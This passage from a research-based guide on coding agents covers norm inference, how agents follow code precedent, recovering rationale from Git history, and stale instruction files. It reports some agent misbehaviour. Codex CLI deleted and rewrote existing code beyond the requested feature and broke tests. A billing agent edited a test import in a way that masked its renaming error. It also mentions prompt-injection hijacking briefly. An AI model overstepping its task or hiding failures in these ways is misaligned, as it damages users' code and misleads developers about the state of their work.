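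RepoNorm takes some norms from written guides and infers others from code. The RepoNorm paper illustrates the inference with Jinja's filters, which are functions that a page template can apply to a value. The filter `first` returns the first item in a list. Both `first` and `random` return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. From these two cases, a language model infers a tentative rule that every filter that turns a list into a single value does the same.

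An ordinary program then lists all the functions in the filters file, so that the check covers more than the examples that suggested the rule. The model inspects them and finds five filters that fit: `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`. Two don't fit, because with an empty list `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string.

Five of the seven filters fit the rule, which gives a z of about −1.6, so a tool that only counted matches would rank the rule low. RepoNorm instead compares the exceptions with the rest. The five filters that fit each select an item from the list, while `sum` and `join` combine the items, so RepoNorm narrows the rule to filters that select an item and checks it again. It also doesn't count `min` and `max` as two independent examples, because they share a helper function.

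Before accepting the rule, RepoNorm compares it with the current code again and can consult the Git history. Jinja's history shows that developers kept the behaviour when they moved a second version of `first` into the same file. This supports the rule, but RepoNorm doesn't count the moved code as a new example.

Narrowing a rule's scope is risky because any rule fits perfectly if its scope excludes every exception. RepoNorm limits the number of revisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A better safeguard is to check whether the narrower scope makes sense. For Jinja it does, because an empty list has no first item, whereas the sum of no numbers can reasonably be zero.

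The billing agent could have examined its exception the same way. If the stock recount script is in the same repository, searching for `_nightly` would have found it. Two scripts are far too few for a useful z, but when two scripts with unrelated jobs share an unusual ending, that is a good reason to ask what runs them.

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm's lists on 121 tasks from six Python projects, with three models. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, average compliance with the relevant norms rose from 65.6% to 72.6%. The other two models gained about five and six percentage points. Most of the improvement was in duties such as writing tests and updating documentation, where DeepSeek's compliance rose from 33.8% to 49.2%. Compliance with norms about the program's behaviour changed by less than three points for every model, and the changes could have been due to chance.

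The share of solutions that passed all the functional tests was 6 to 9 percentage points higher with the lists, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even DeepSeek with RepoNorm passed all the tests and all the norm checks on only 10 of the 121 tasks.

In a sample of 300 entries from RepoNorm's lists, 86% were accurate in every detail. GPT-6 Astra judged the accuracy, and it matched two human reviewers in about 90% of the cases where they agreed with each other. But the lists fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms that the tasks called for, or 22%. A looser version covered 52.5%, but accuracy fell to 75%. An agent can therefore give considerable weight to a norm on the list, but there may be other norms that the list omits.

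The experiment didn't distinguish between norms that RepoNorm inferred from code and norms it found in written guides. The largest gains were in the kinds of duty that contribution guides often spell out, so the results provide little evidence of how well the tool infers unwritten rules.

### How agents follow precedent

Agents also treat existing code as a precedent to imitate when they write new code. Zhu and colleagues ran 5,625 trials to measure how much existing code influences them. Most trials used a small task-management program with six endpoints (functions that each answer one kind of web request), three for tasks and three for projects. Two Claude Code agents and two Codex agents had to add another endpoint for tasks. Each trial left one choice open, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text, and the tests accepted either option.

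With no endpoints to imitate, the four agents chose the same options in 359 of 360 trials. When all six existing endpoints did the opposite of what the agents had chosen, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 trials. This second result is less striking because the prompt included an instruction to follow the code's conventions, though it didn't specify what they were.

Agents worked in four open-source projects without guidance about the choice being tested. All 945 solutions that worked and could be classified handled errors the same way as nearby code. Nearby code had less influence on the format of responses. Agents preferred to return data directly, and when nearby code wrapped it in an extra layer, only 70% of solutions did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out the wrapper in all 30 of its trials on one project. Zhu and colleagues report that agents followed nearby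 code 85% of the time for this choice, but that figure includes trials in which the code already matched the agents' preference.

Both the number of examples and their location mattered. In the task-management program, agents adopted an unusual option in 21% of trials when one of the three task endpoints used it, 49% when two did and 96% when all three did. When all three project endpoints used it and the task endpoints didn't, the rate was 4%. In 45 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, some or all of the project endpoints returned IDs as text, and the agent always had those files in its context. It discussed the conflict in 22 of these trials but still followed the task files.

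Nearby code is often the better guide, but it can be out of date. Suppose a new phone app misreads long numbers, so the team switches the project endpoints to text IDs and plans to update the task endpoints later. An agent that adds a task endpoint in the meantime will probably copy the numeric IDs from the existing task endpoints, and the app will misread them.

Moving the examples between task files could also change the result completely. When two of the three task files used text IDs, Codex running GPT-6 Sol adopted text IDs in none, eight or all of 15 trials, depending on which two files used them. In another test, a single example in the file that lists tasks led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to change its naming style in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in the other task files had no effect. Location had no clear effect on Claude Opus 4.8.

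Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the listing file had so much influence. The new endpoint retrieves a task, which is more like listing tasks than creating or updating them, so the agents may have copied the closest match. If so, they behaved very differently from a statistic that gives every example equal weight.

A written rule was more reliable than an example. When all six endpoints contradicted what the researchers wanted, agents given a rule that explicitly took priority over existing code produced the right result in 59 of 60 trials. Agents given an example in the prompt did so in 38, and agents given no guidance never did. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

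These trials gave the agent one current rule that applied directly to its task, but real projects often have many more. When Dang and colleagues collected a project's rules in one file and told agents to read it, compliance improved by only 8.75% on average.

Agents may also imitate less faithfully in everyday work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites research in which agents' pull requests needed substantial revision to meet project conventions. It also cites a finding that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks (stand-ins for parts of a program), compared with 26% of other test commits. This difference suggests that agents bring their own habits, but it doesn't show that they broke any project's rules.

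### Copying a pattern without its purpose

Because Zhu and colleagues assigned the patterns in their experiments, the patterns had no original purpose to discover. The agents copied them anyway, so imitation doesn't show that an agent has understood why a pattern exists.

Copying can still protect a functional convention. An agent that had copied Tiktoken's repair for malformed characters would have handled them correctly, even without knowing why the repair was there. Copying the verb names in the billing folder had the opposite effect.

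Models also reproduce patterns that nobody wants. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven older models, including versions of ChatGPT, completed bug-prone code. About 44% of the bugs they wrote were identical to bugs programmers had made before. The models may have memorized some of these from their training data.

To test whether an agent understands a convention, researchers would need tasks in which copying the pattern gives the wrong result. Suppose nine of the ten scripts in a folder have names ending in `_nightly`, which makes them run every night, and a developer asks for a script that charges every customer a one-off fee. An agent that copies the ending will charge customers every night, while one that knows what the ending does will leave it off, even though this makes the folder less consistent.

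## Reasons recorded in a project's history

An agent is less likely to misuse the `_nightly` ending if it knows why the ending exists, and somebody may have written the reason down. Many commit messages, however, describe only what the code does and omit the rationale, which is the reason developers wrote it that way. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) gives the example of a commit titled "handle expired token refresh". The code already shows that it handles expired tokens, but the title leaves out the incident that prompted the change.

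Stetsenko also gives a fuller message for a change of this kind. Users were losing their sessions without warning during long operations because the login service reported expired tokens with inconsistent error codes, so the program renews the token after any error code from 400 to 499. An agent that read only the short title might change the program to renew the token only after the code that officially means "unauthorized", and users would lose their sessions again.

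### Questions that developers can't answer

People often fail to find the reason too. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia watched 17 Microsoft developers for about 90 minutes each and logged what the developers tried to find out. Venolia's *The Next IDE* (2010) lists 18 searches from that study for why code worked the way it did, one of which took 21 minutes. The developers found the answer in five, put off or abandoned eight, and hadn't finished the other five when the observation ended.

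Ko and colleagues found that in most cases, only a coworker knew the reason for a design. One developer described long design meetings that ended in agreement, but said that "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". Some developers hesitated to explain their reasons in code comments because submitting any code change took effort. When developers did look for written reasons, they searched the change history and old bug reports, much as an agent would.

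In *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers asked 179 Microsoft developers which questions about code they had recently found hard to answer. Rationale was the largest of 21 categories, with 42 reports, some of them about naming. Nine developers wanted to know whether something was "intentional, accidental, or a hack". The counts reflect which questions developers remembered as hard, not how often such questions come up.

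Both studies come from a single company and are much older than coding agents. An agent can read commit messages much faster than a developer can, but the developers in these studies could easily ask a nearby colleague a question.

### Where the reasons are

Open-source projects discuss more of their work in writing, but the reasons for changes are scattered. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched commit messages, issues, pull requests, code reviews and comments for the reasons behind 63 commits from five Java projects. They found the goal of the change, such as adding an option, for 61 commits, but the need for it, meaning the problem that prompted the change, for only 34. The commit message itself stated the need in ten cases. An agent that read only commit messages would therefore learn the need behind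 16% of these changes, compared with 54% if it read all the sources.

Developers had discussed alternative solutions for nine of the commits. Sun and colleagues found no record of constraints, meaning restrictions on how a developer could make the change. The billing server's file pattern is one such restriction. Only 3 of the 68 sets of inline comments contained any rationale.

The sample is small, and it leaves out very large commits, mailing lists and chat. It also comes from well-known projects that discuss their work in public, so a company's internal repository may well contain fewer recorded reasons.

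A commit in the networking library OkHttp has the message "Dropping ALPN support". ALPN lets a program and a server agree on which protocol to use. An agent might take the missing support for an oversight and restore it. However, a comment in the code mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4, and two issues explain that the relevant Android function could crash the program when several threads used it. An agent that read the comment and the issues would know why the support was removed, and would know to check whether OkHttp still has to run on Android 4.4 before restoring it.

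*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) observes that reviewers make their reasons harder to find by mixing several concerns in one comment, or by proposing a solution in one place and justifying it elsewhere. Sun and colleagues' tool, Argus, uses a language model to pick out the relevant sentences and summarise them. It found 93.2% of the sentences that people had marked as goals, needs or alternatives, but only 51.4% of its picks were correct. An agent using such a tool should read the original discussion before acting on the summary.

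### Tracing one line to its reason

Suppose a developer asks an agent to simplify the billing company's refund script, `refunds.py`. Before changing any balances, the script locks the accounts involved so that no other program can change them at the same time. Just before it does so, there is this line:

`accounts.sort(key=account_id)`

Customers don't care about the order of their refunds, and the tests pass without the line that sets it. Before deleting the line, the agent checks its history.

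The command `git blame refunds.py` lists the last commit that changed each line. For this line, it lists a commit called "Format code", which edited 340 files. The formatter had only removed the spaces around an equals sign, so this commit doesn't explain the sort. The agent can repeat the command with `-w`, which ignores changes in spacing, or with `--ignore-rev` and the formatting commit's identifier. Git then lists an older commit, "Split payments module", which moved the function out of `payments.py`, so the line is older than that commit too.

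The agent next runs `git log -S"accounts.sort("`, which finds commits that added or removed this text in any file. It chooses a piece of the line that the formatter left alone. Had it searched for `key=account_id`, the trail would have ended at the formatting commit, because the older version had spaces in it. The search finds four commits:

| Commit, oldest first | What it did |
|---|---|
| Fix stuck refunds (#482) | Added the line to `payments.py` and a matching one to `charges.py` |
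| Remove unneeded sort | Deleted the line from `payments.py` |
| Revert "Remove unneeded sort" | Restored it |
| Split payments module | Moved it to `refunds.py` |

The first message gives a goal but no explanation, so the agent opens issue 482, which describes a deadlock. One night, the refund script had locked account 7 and was waiting for account 12, while the script that collects monthly charges had locked account 12 and was waiting for account 7. To make such deadlocks impossible, the team decided that every script should lock accounts in order of their ID, which is why the commit changed `charges.py`. An agent using only co-change counts might have missed the link, since the two files needed this edit together only once.

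The revert is a strong warning by itself, because somebody already tried what the agent was about to do and somebody undid it. Git's standard revert message names the canceled commit but gives no reason, so the agent may have to look at issues opened between the original commit and the revert. Here it finds one reporting that refunds had stuck again.

The agent still has to check whether the reason applies today. It opens `charges.py` and sees that the script locks accounts in the same order, so it keeps the sort and adds a comment citing the issue. If the charges script no longer locked accounts, the original reason would be gone, though a newer script might rely on the order.

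An agent with only a copy of the code can't open number 482, because issues and pull requests are usually stored on a service such as GitHub, not in the Git repository. If the commit message gives no number, an agent with access to the service can search it for discussions that mention the commit's identifier. Sun and colleagues combined these methods and retrieved 114 issues and pull requests, but set aside 41 because those were mainly about another change.

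Some automated systems download only the latest commit to save time. `git blame` then attributes every line to that commit, so the agent has to fetch the rest of the history before the output is useful.

`git blame` covers only the lines inside a file, so an agent needs a different command to investigate a convention in the file's name. For the invoice script, the agent can run `git log --follow --name-status -- invoices_nightly.py` to find the commits that renamed it.

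### How much history has helped agents

Researchers have mostly tested whether history helps agents find and fix bugs. Fixing bugs is different from recognising a convention that has to stay, but these tests do show whether agents can use old commits.

*HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent the locations of faulty lines and information from the commits that `git blame` listed for them. With the strongest of three models, the most useful kind of history increased the number of repaired bugs by 4.4% in a collection of Java bugs and 1.1% in one of Python bugs. With weaker models, the gain was as high as 64.3%. Counting every bug repaired with at least one of three kinds of history raised the Java total from 522 to 684 out of 854, but three attempts are likely to repair more bugs than one even without history.

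For 28.9% of the Java bugs and 12.6% of the Python bugs, there was no commit to look up because the fix only added new code. An agent has the same problem when a project is missing something its conventions require, such as an entry in a list, because there is no existing line to trace back to the reason.

Searching a project's history can help an agent find the right code, but may mislead it when the history is short. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that could search up to 7,000 past commits and their linked issues, and read summaries of the most frequently edited files. The agent had to name the files that a fix would change. On 500 tasks, its first five guesses included all of them 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% without the commits and summaries. But in the projects with the shortest histories, the rate was lower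 with them, at 54.3% compared with 67.4%. That group had only 46 tasks, and the model, GPT-4o, is old. Still, an agent that searches a short history may find commits that merely resemble its problem and choose the wrong files.

A text search will miss related commits when they use quite different words. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Chronos, in which a language model condenses each past pull request into a card with four parts: a summary, search cues, the motivation and the solution. Chronos links two cards when, for example, their pull requests changed mostly the same files or one cites the other. When the agent searches for cards that match its task, Chronos also returns cards linked to them.

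People who judged the results for 100 tasks found 2.87 of every ten cards useful, compared with 1.24 when the search didn't follow links, so most cards were still not useful. Across six models, Chronos raised the average share of solved tasks from 69.2% to 72.9%, but the full system also has two agents write competing patches and a third choose between them. With one of the models, the full system raised the share from 76.4% to 79.8%, while a single agent with access to the cards reached 78.4% or 77.8%, depending on its instructions.

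The cards have two drawbacks for an agent investigating a convention. Every card has a motivation, but Sun and colleagues found no stated need for nearly half of the commits they studied. The model that writes the cards may therefore guess, and the agent could mistake the guess for a recorded reason. Yin and colleagues also tell that model to remove version numbers and most file paths. In a case like OkHttp's, the card could omit that the problem affected Android 4.4, and the agent would have to read the original pull request to learn whether the reason still applied.

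### Helpful and misleading messages

Agents often deliver their work as one large change, which gives later readers little information. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) points out that one big commit and a series of small ones can contain the same code but differ in how easily people can review them, search them or undo one part. Jiang, Kim and colleagues tested whether small commits help agents repair broken code in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026). They collected 453 patches in which an agent had broken tests that used to pass. Their tool split each patch into an ordered series of commits, wrote a message for each, and checked that the tests could at least load after every step. It then used `git bisect`, which tests selected points in the history, to find the commit that probably caused the failure.

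Other agents then tried to repair the damage. When given the new history and the suspected commit, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 31.3% of attempts, up from 26.9%, and Nemotron in 36.0%, up from 30.8%. Histories from two other tools, without the `git bisect` result, raised success rates by only 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. This suggests that much of the benefit came from locating the faulty commit, although the histories also differed.

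Four more models tried 150 of the patches. With the history, two improved, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 61.3%, and GPT-6-Luna fell from 50.0% to 48.7%. GPT-6-Luna fixed the original failures more often, but it also broke other working tests in 43.3% of its attempts, up from 34.0%. Five of the six models caused more new failures when they had the history. An agent can know where a fault began and still not know what else depends on the code it is about to change.

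In one case, a commit message did supply that knowledge. An agent working on pydantic-xml, a library for reading XML files, had added a call to `consume()`, which marks part of a file as processed. The call also erases that part's contents, and the agent had put it before the code that reads them. Without the history, Qwen eventually removed the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. In an attempt with the history, Qwen read that the call stops the program from reporting processed parts as unexpected, so it kept the call and moved it after the code that reads the contents.

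Another message had the opposite effect. An agent had deleted some line breaks from the help text of a program called poethepoet, and eight tests failed. The commit message called the line breaks "redundant" because other code supposedly added them. Qwen found the deletion and repeatedly proposed to undo it, but each time it reread the message and wondered whether the tests were wrong. It ran out of steps without changing anything. On a second attempt with the same message, it had similar doubts but restored the line breaks, which fixed all eight tests.

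A model wrote the misleading message afterwards, while sorting another agent's changes into commits, so it didn't record anybody's reasoning. People write wrong explanations too, and Venolia warned in 2010 that project archives are "biased and full of errors". The agent should test any claim about the code that it finds in a recorded reason. Here, the failing tests showed that nothing else was adding the line breaks.

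### Recording constraints and rejected options

It would help if whoever makes a change recorded the reason at the time. Stetsenko's Lore is a proposal for doing this in the commit message, with labelled lines that Git already recognises, called trailers. `Constraint` is for limits that shaped the decision, `Rejected` for options the author ruled out and why, and `Directive` for instructions to anyone who changes the code later. Other labels record how confident the author was and what nobody had tested. For the invoice script, the message might have been:

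```
Stop the server from running unfinished scripts

Constraint: The server runs only files ending in _nightly.py
Rejected: Run every script in the folder | charged customers twice
Directive: Keep the _nightly ending when renaming this file
```

The billing agent would have found the answers to its questions in these lines, which also record constraints, the information missing from all 63 commits in Sun and colleagues' sample. An agent can write such lines quickly just after finishing a task, because the options it considered are still in its context. A team could also put the directive in an instruction file, where an agent might see it without searching.

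Lore is untested. Stetsenko proposes a six-month trial in which one team uses Lore and another writes ordinary commit messages, but reports no results. The trial would measure, among other things, how often agents suggest an approach the team has already rejected.

Stetsenko argues that a commit message can't stop matching its code, as separate documentation can, because Git stores the two together. But the facts behind a message can change, so if the company replaces its server, the constraint above will be false and still in the history. The Lore design includes a command for finding constraints that may be out of date, though the agent would still have to check them. Stetsenko also concedes that people may approve poor messages without reading them properly. And an agent can record only what it knows, so one that renamed the invoice script without knowing about the server could have written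 a tidy, confident message that didn't mention it.

### When the search finds nothing

A convention may have a purpose even if an agent finds no recorded reason for it. If half of a project's odd conventions have a purpose, and developers record purposes as often as they recorded needs in Sun and colleagues' sample, finding no reason in the commit messages lowers the chance that a convention has a purpose only from 50% to 46%. If the agent also finds none in the issues, pull requests, reviews and comments, the chance falls to 32%.

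A project's history can be useful even when it doesn't explain a convention. Suppose the agent traces `invoices_nightly.py` and finds that it was called `invoices.py` until two years ago, when a single commit added `_nightly` to both this script and the stock recount script. The commit message is "Rename scripts", with no issue number. The agent still doesn't know what the ending is for, but it has evidence that somebody chose it deliberately, and the commit includes that person's name.

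## Instruction files, and what happens when they contradict the code

Once a developer has worked out why the filename `invoices_nightly.py` needs its ending, they can add a line explaining it to the project's instruction file, so that later agents don't have to search the history. But that line can become false, and agents tend to obey it anyway.

### Commands and descriptions

"Run the tests before committing" is a command that stays valid however the code changes. "Use print for progress messages" is also worded as a command, but it often just records what the code did when somebody wrote the line. If the team later switches to a logging library, the line will still read as an order but will no longer describe the code correctly.

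Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level of 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. On average, 52.6% of the statements in a repository's files were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and the rest were references, such as commands and pointers to other documents. A language model sorted the statements, and a human who reviewed a small sample agreed with it on rules and descriptions a little over 80% of the time. The line about print would probably count as a rule even though a change in the code can falsify it, so the share of statements that can be falsified this way is likely to be higher than 29.8%.

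Maintainers had edited 81.8% of these sets of instructions since creating them, but an edit doesn't mean that anyone reread the whole file. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three outdated lines in active projects. The lines had survived 2, 4 and 13 later edits to their files.

### Paths, test commands and architecture rules

Wrong paths are easy to detect, because a file or folder either exists or doesn't. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,346 open-source projects and estimated that about 98% were accurate. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) searched 356 repositories for references to code that had since disappeared. Its tool flagged 1.27% of the references, but 23.0% of the repositories had at least one flagged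 reference. In a sample of 50 flagged references, 32 were actually outdated.

One wrong path in an instruction file can keep an agent from running the tests, its main safeguard. The instruction file of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, gave a command for running one group of tests, but the developers had moved those tests to another folder. Mehtiyev and colleagues planted bugs in the code and asked agents to fix them. With the outdated command in the file, agents tried the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. Pytest found no tests there and exited with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, so the shell reported success. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

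The agents still fixed nearly every bug, but none of the study's 732 runs corrected an instruction file, so the next agent would have had the same trouble. Correcting the outdated command worked better than deleting it. Sonnet typically needed about six tool calls with the right command, and about eight with either the outdated command or no command.

Rules about a program's architecture are less accurate than paths. Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules that a program could check, such as "never import the server's code into the client". Their checker flagged 51 as already broken on the day they were written, and human reviewers confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of all the rules. In most of the others, the checker had misread the rule or missed an exception. The true number may be higher, because the reviewers also found violations of 5 of 40 rules that had passed the check.

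In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the code that broke the rules was older than the project's first instruction file. It had never followed these rules, so it hadn't drifted away from them.

### What agents do when the file is out of date

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard and working code that contradicted it. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials. In a further experiment, the standard required the worse practice, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. An outdated standard like this was worse than none, since agents given it never chose the better practice, while agents with only the code chose it in 33% of their decisions.

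*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested this on a larger scale and tried a remedy. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, including how to report progress, store money and signal errors. Each kind appeared in both directions. For example, the file might prescribe logging while the code used print, or the reverse, so a model's general tendency to use logging couldn't decide the result. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature that required four or five such choices. Each agent attempted every project twice without extra guidance and twice with it, for 320 runs in total.

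Without guidance, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. In one reply, it said the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. For money and configuration, fewer than half of its choices followed the file.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the file called for plain text constants where the code defined a type called `Column`. Asked only for a new feature, the agent deleted the type, and the tests that imported it could no longer run.

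The remedy was a sentence instructing the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. It was added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code any more, all the tests passed, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run. The request for a report alone can't explain the change, because Claude Code had already been reporting conflicts while following the documentation.

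### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how each source reaches the model. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message, under a preamble which says that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The model sees existing code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. AI companies train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, since otherwise anyone could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page. The model therefore gives more weight to an outdated line in CLAUDE.md than to the code it once described. The preamble isn't essential, because Codex CLI adds nothing like it and followed the file even more often than Claude Code did.

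This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The file and the code differed in wording as well as delivery, since the file stated a rule and the code only showed a pattern. The extra sentence was a direct order about this conflict, so agents might have obeyed it regardless of why they had preferred the file before. A better test would put the same outdated line in an ordinary document the agent has to open with a tool. If the agent still preferred the line to the code, the wording would matter more than the delivery.

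A more serious limit of the experiment, for anyone thinking of adopting the sentence, is that the file was outdated and the code was right in all 40 projects.

### When the file is right and the code is old

In a variation on the earlier example, the team whose phone app misreads long numbers has switched the project endpoints to text IDs but hasn't yet converted the task endpoints. It has also added "Return IDs as text" to its instruction file. A developer asks an agent to add another task endpoint.

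Without Xu and Wu's sentence in the user's personal file, the agent will probably do the right thing, since Zhu and colleagues found that a written rule usually overrides precedent. With the sentence there, the agent has an instruction to follow precedent instead. The neighbouring task endpoints return numbers, so it returns a number too, and the app misreads it. If agents obeyed the sentence as often as they did in the experiment, they would choose the old form about nine times in ten. Nobody has published a test of this situation, but Ghimire and Damian propose a similar one, in which agents work on code that already breaks a written rule.

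Their data suggest that this situation is common, at least for architecture rules. They confirmed 33 rules that the code broke from the start, whereas their checker found only four that held at first and were broken later. However, the projects' histories covered a median of only 67 days, so few rules had time to go out of date. Not all of the 33 rules describe a migration, but several clearly do. One file told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because "we are actively removing it". The code contained 132 MUI imports at the time. An agent that gave priority to the existing code would have added more.

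An agent can often tell the two situations apart from the project's history. If the team replaced print with logging after somebody wrote the line about print, the line is out of date. If the contradicting code is older than the line, the line may be a goal the team hasn't reached. The direction of later changes is also evidence. The MUI imports fell from 132 to 74 during the study, so the team was evidently carrying out its plan. In another project, a rule against using Go's standard `encoding/json` package in business code had 107 violations at both the start and the end. That could be a stalled migration or a rule nobody means to enforce, and only the team can say which.

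A line in an instruction file can be wrong from the start, so its age isn't conclusive. Some of the false paths that Ghimire and Damian found belonged to layouts that teams had planned but never built, and others seemed to be invented. Nearly 16% of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census showed signs of a command that generates such a file automatically, so perhaps nobody thought hard about a given line.

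A safer version of the sentence might tell the agent to follow the code when the documentation describes an earlier state of it, but to follow the documentation when it announces a change. This would work only if teams marked their goals as goals. Ghimire and Damian recommend that a rule of this kind state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the IDs, the entry could be:

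```
New endpoints return IDs as text. The phone app misreads long numbers.
Not converted yet: the task endpoints. Don't copy their numeric IDs.
Don't convert them as part of other work: older apps still expect numbers.
```

The last line guards against what Codex CLI did in 20 runs. Even when the instruction file is right, rewriting old code to match it can break anything that still depends on the old form.

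### Turning rules into automatic checks

A team can also turn a rule into a program that checks for violations. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) does this for a whole instruction file. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, because "Use pytest" under "Backend" shouldn't apply to the website. A language model then rewrites each rule so that it makes sense by itself, and sorts it by whether a check would have to examine the commands an agent runs, patterns in the code, or the structure of the project. Another model writes the check.

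Microsoft's instruction file for its VS Code editor, for example, forbids the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov intercepts calls to `npm` with a small program that blocks this command and prints the rule and what to do instead. For principles that need judgment, such as not touching another component's stored settings, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

Sharma tested the system on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. With ContextCov, 88.3% of the final patches broke none of the checked rules, compared with 67.0% when the agent only had the instruction file and 50.3% when a second model reviewed the agent's work against the file. The comparison favours ContextCov, because the same checks that guided its agent were used to score all the patches. A model wrote the instruction files from the projects' contribution guides and settings.

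A check enforces a rule even when the rule is bad. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so if a file says "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages), it blocks three rival tools everywhere, even if the author meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that every such block is useful, because either the agent was wrong or the file needs correcting. That holds if somebody investigates the block, but in an unattended run, an outdated check may push the agent into writing outdated code.

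Migrations need special handling here too. ContextCov's checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in existing code, and about 83% of a sample were genuine. An agent told to fix them all would have to rewrite a lot of old code. For the MUI rule, a team could instead list the 74 remaining imports as exceptions, reject only new ones, and shorten the list as the migration proceeds.

The checks themselves also need to be tested. The system in *TellOnce* (2026) tests each new check on three to nine cases, including some that follow the rule, some that break it and some to which it doesn't apply. If the system can't produce a reliable check, the rule remains as written guidance.

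A check can protect a functional convention even when the agent can't inspect the program that relies on it. The billing company could add a test that fails if no file called `invoices_nightly.py` exists. The agent that renamed the script ran the test suite, so it would have seen the failure. But it had also updated an import in a test file to match the new name, and it might have "fixed" this test in the same way. The company should therefore explain in the failure message that a job on another server finds the script by the ending of its filename.

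According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), repeating a rule in the instruction file adds little when a tool already enforces it, and takes up context that could hold other rules. This applies best to style rules, but for a convention like `_nightly`, a line in the file can keep the agent from planning a rename that the test would reject.

### What a useful entry says

Most instructions don't explain themselves. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives gave no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any of theirs. An agent that reads "Keep the `_nightly` ending" can obey, but it can't tell whether the rule covers a new script or whether it still applies after the company changes servers. For a functional convention, the entry should name the rule, its consumer, what breaks and who knows about it:

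```
Keep the _nightly.py ending when renaming a script in this folder.
Used by: a job on the billing server that runs every *_nightly.py file.
If broken: the script stops running. No error appears and no test fails.
Ask: the operations team, who manage the server.
Delete this entry when: the server no longer selects scripts by name.
```

An agent also learns from the second line not to give the ending to a script that should run only once, and from the third that a passing test suite proves nothing here. The fourth line matters because the agent can't inspect the server itself. A later maintainer can use the last line to tell when the entry is out of date.

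An entry this long is worth writing only for conventions whose function the code doesn't show, because every line takes up context in every session that loads it. Zarzycki notes that it is still an open question whether giving reasons changes what agents do.

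## Finding a function by making a trial change

When a project's history and written rules don't show what a convention is for, an agent can break the convention in a disposable copy of the project, where a failure harms nobody, and see what fails. A failure usually leads the agent to something that depends on the convention. If nothing fails, that is weaker evidence that the convention has no function, because the copy may not contain whatever depends on it, or the tests may not check it.

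### Running the trial

Git's `worktree` command puts a second working copy of a project in a separate folder, where an agent can rename and delete files without affecting the developer's copy. The agent should run the whole test suite there before changing anything. The new folder won't contain settings files that the project keeps out of Git, so tests that need them will fail. Without this first run, the agent could mistake those failures for effects of its change.

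The agent then searches for the name as text in every file, including configuration, scripts and documentation. By default, some search tools skip hidden folders such as `.github`, where many projects keep their automation. The agent should also search for parts of the name, because a search for the full name would miss the stock recount script, while a search for `_nightly` would find it.

After writing tests that record what the program does now, the agent should first rename the file and change nothing else. The billing agent updated the import in a test file as it renamed the script, which removed the one failure that the rename would have caused. Such failures are useful in a trial because each one leads to something that uses the old name. After reading them, the agent can update the references and run everything again.

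Running only the nearest tests can miss failures. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents changes to Java projects and asked them to update the tests to match. One change altered how jsoup, a library for reading web pages, indents its output. Codex saw one failure when it ran the tests in one file, and found two more in a different part of the project only when it ran the full suite. Searching for tests that import and use the changed code is a poor substitute for a full run, since it found only 66% of the affected tests.

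The agent should also compare things the tests don't check, such as log messages and the files the build generates. A log line that changes from "Loaded 12 plugins" to "Loaded 11 plugins" can reveal a lost file even though every test passes.

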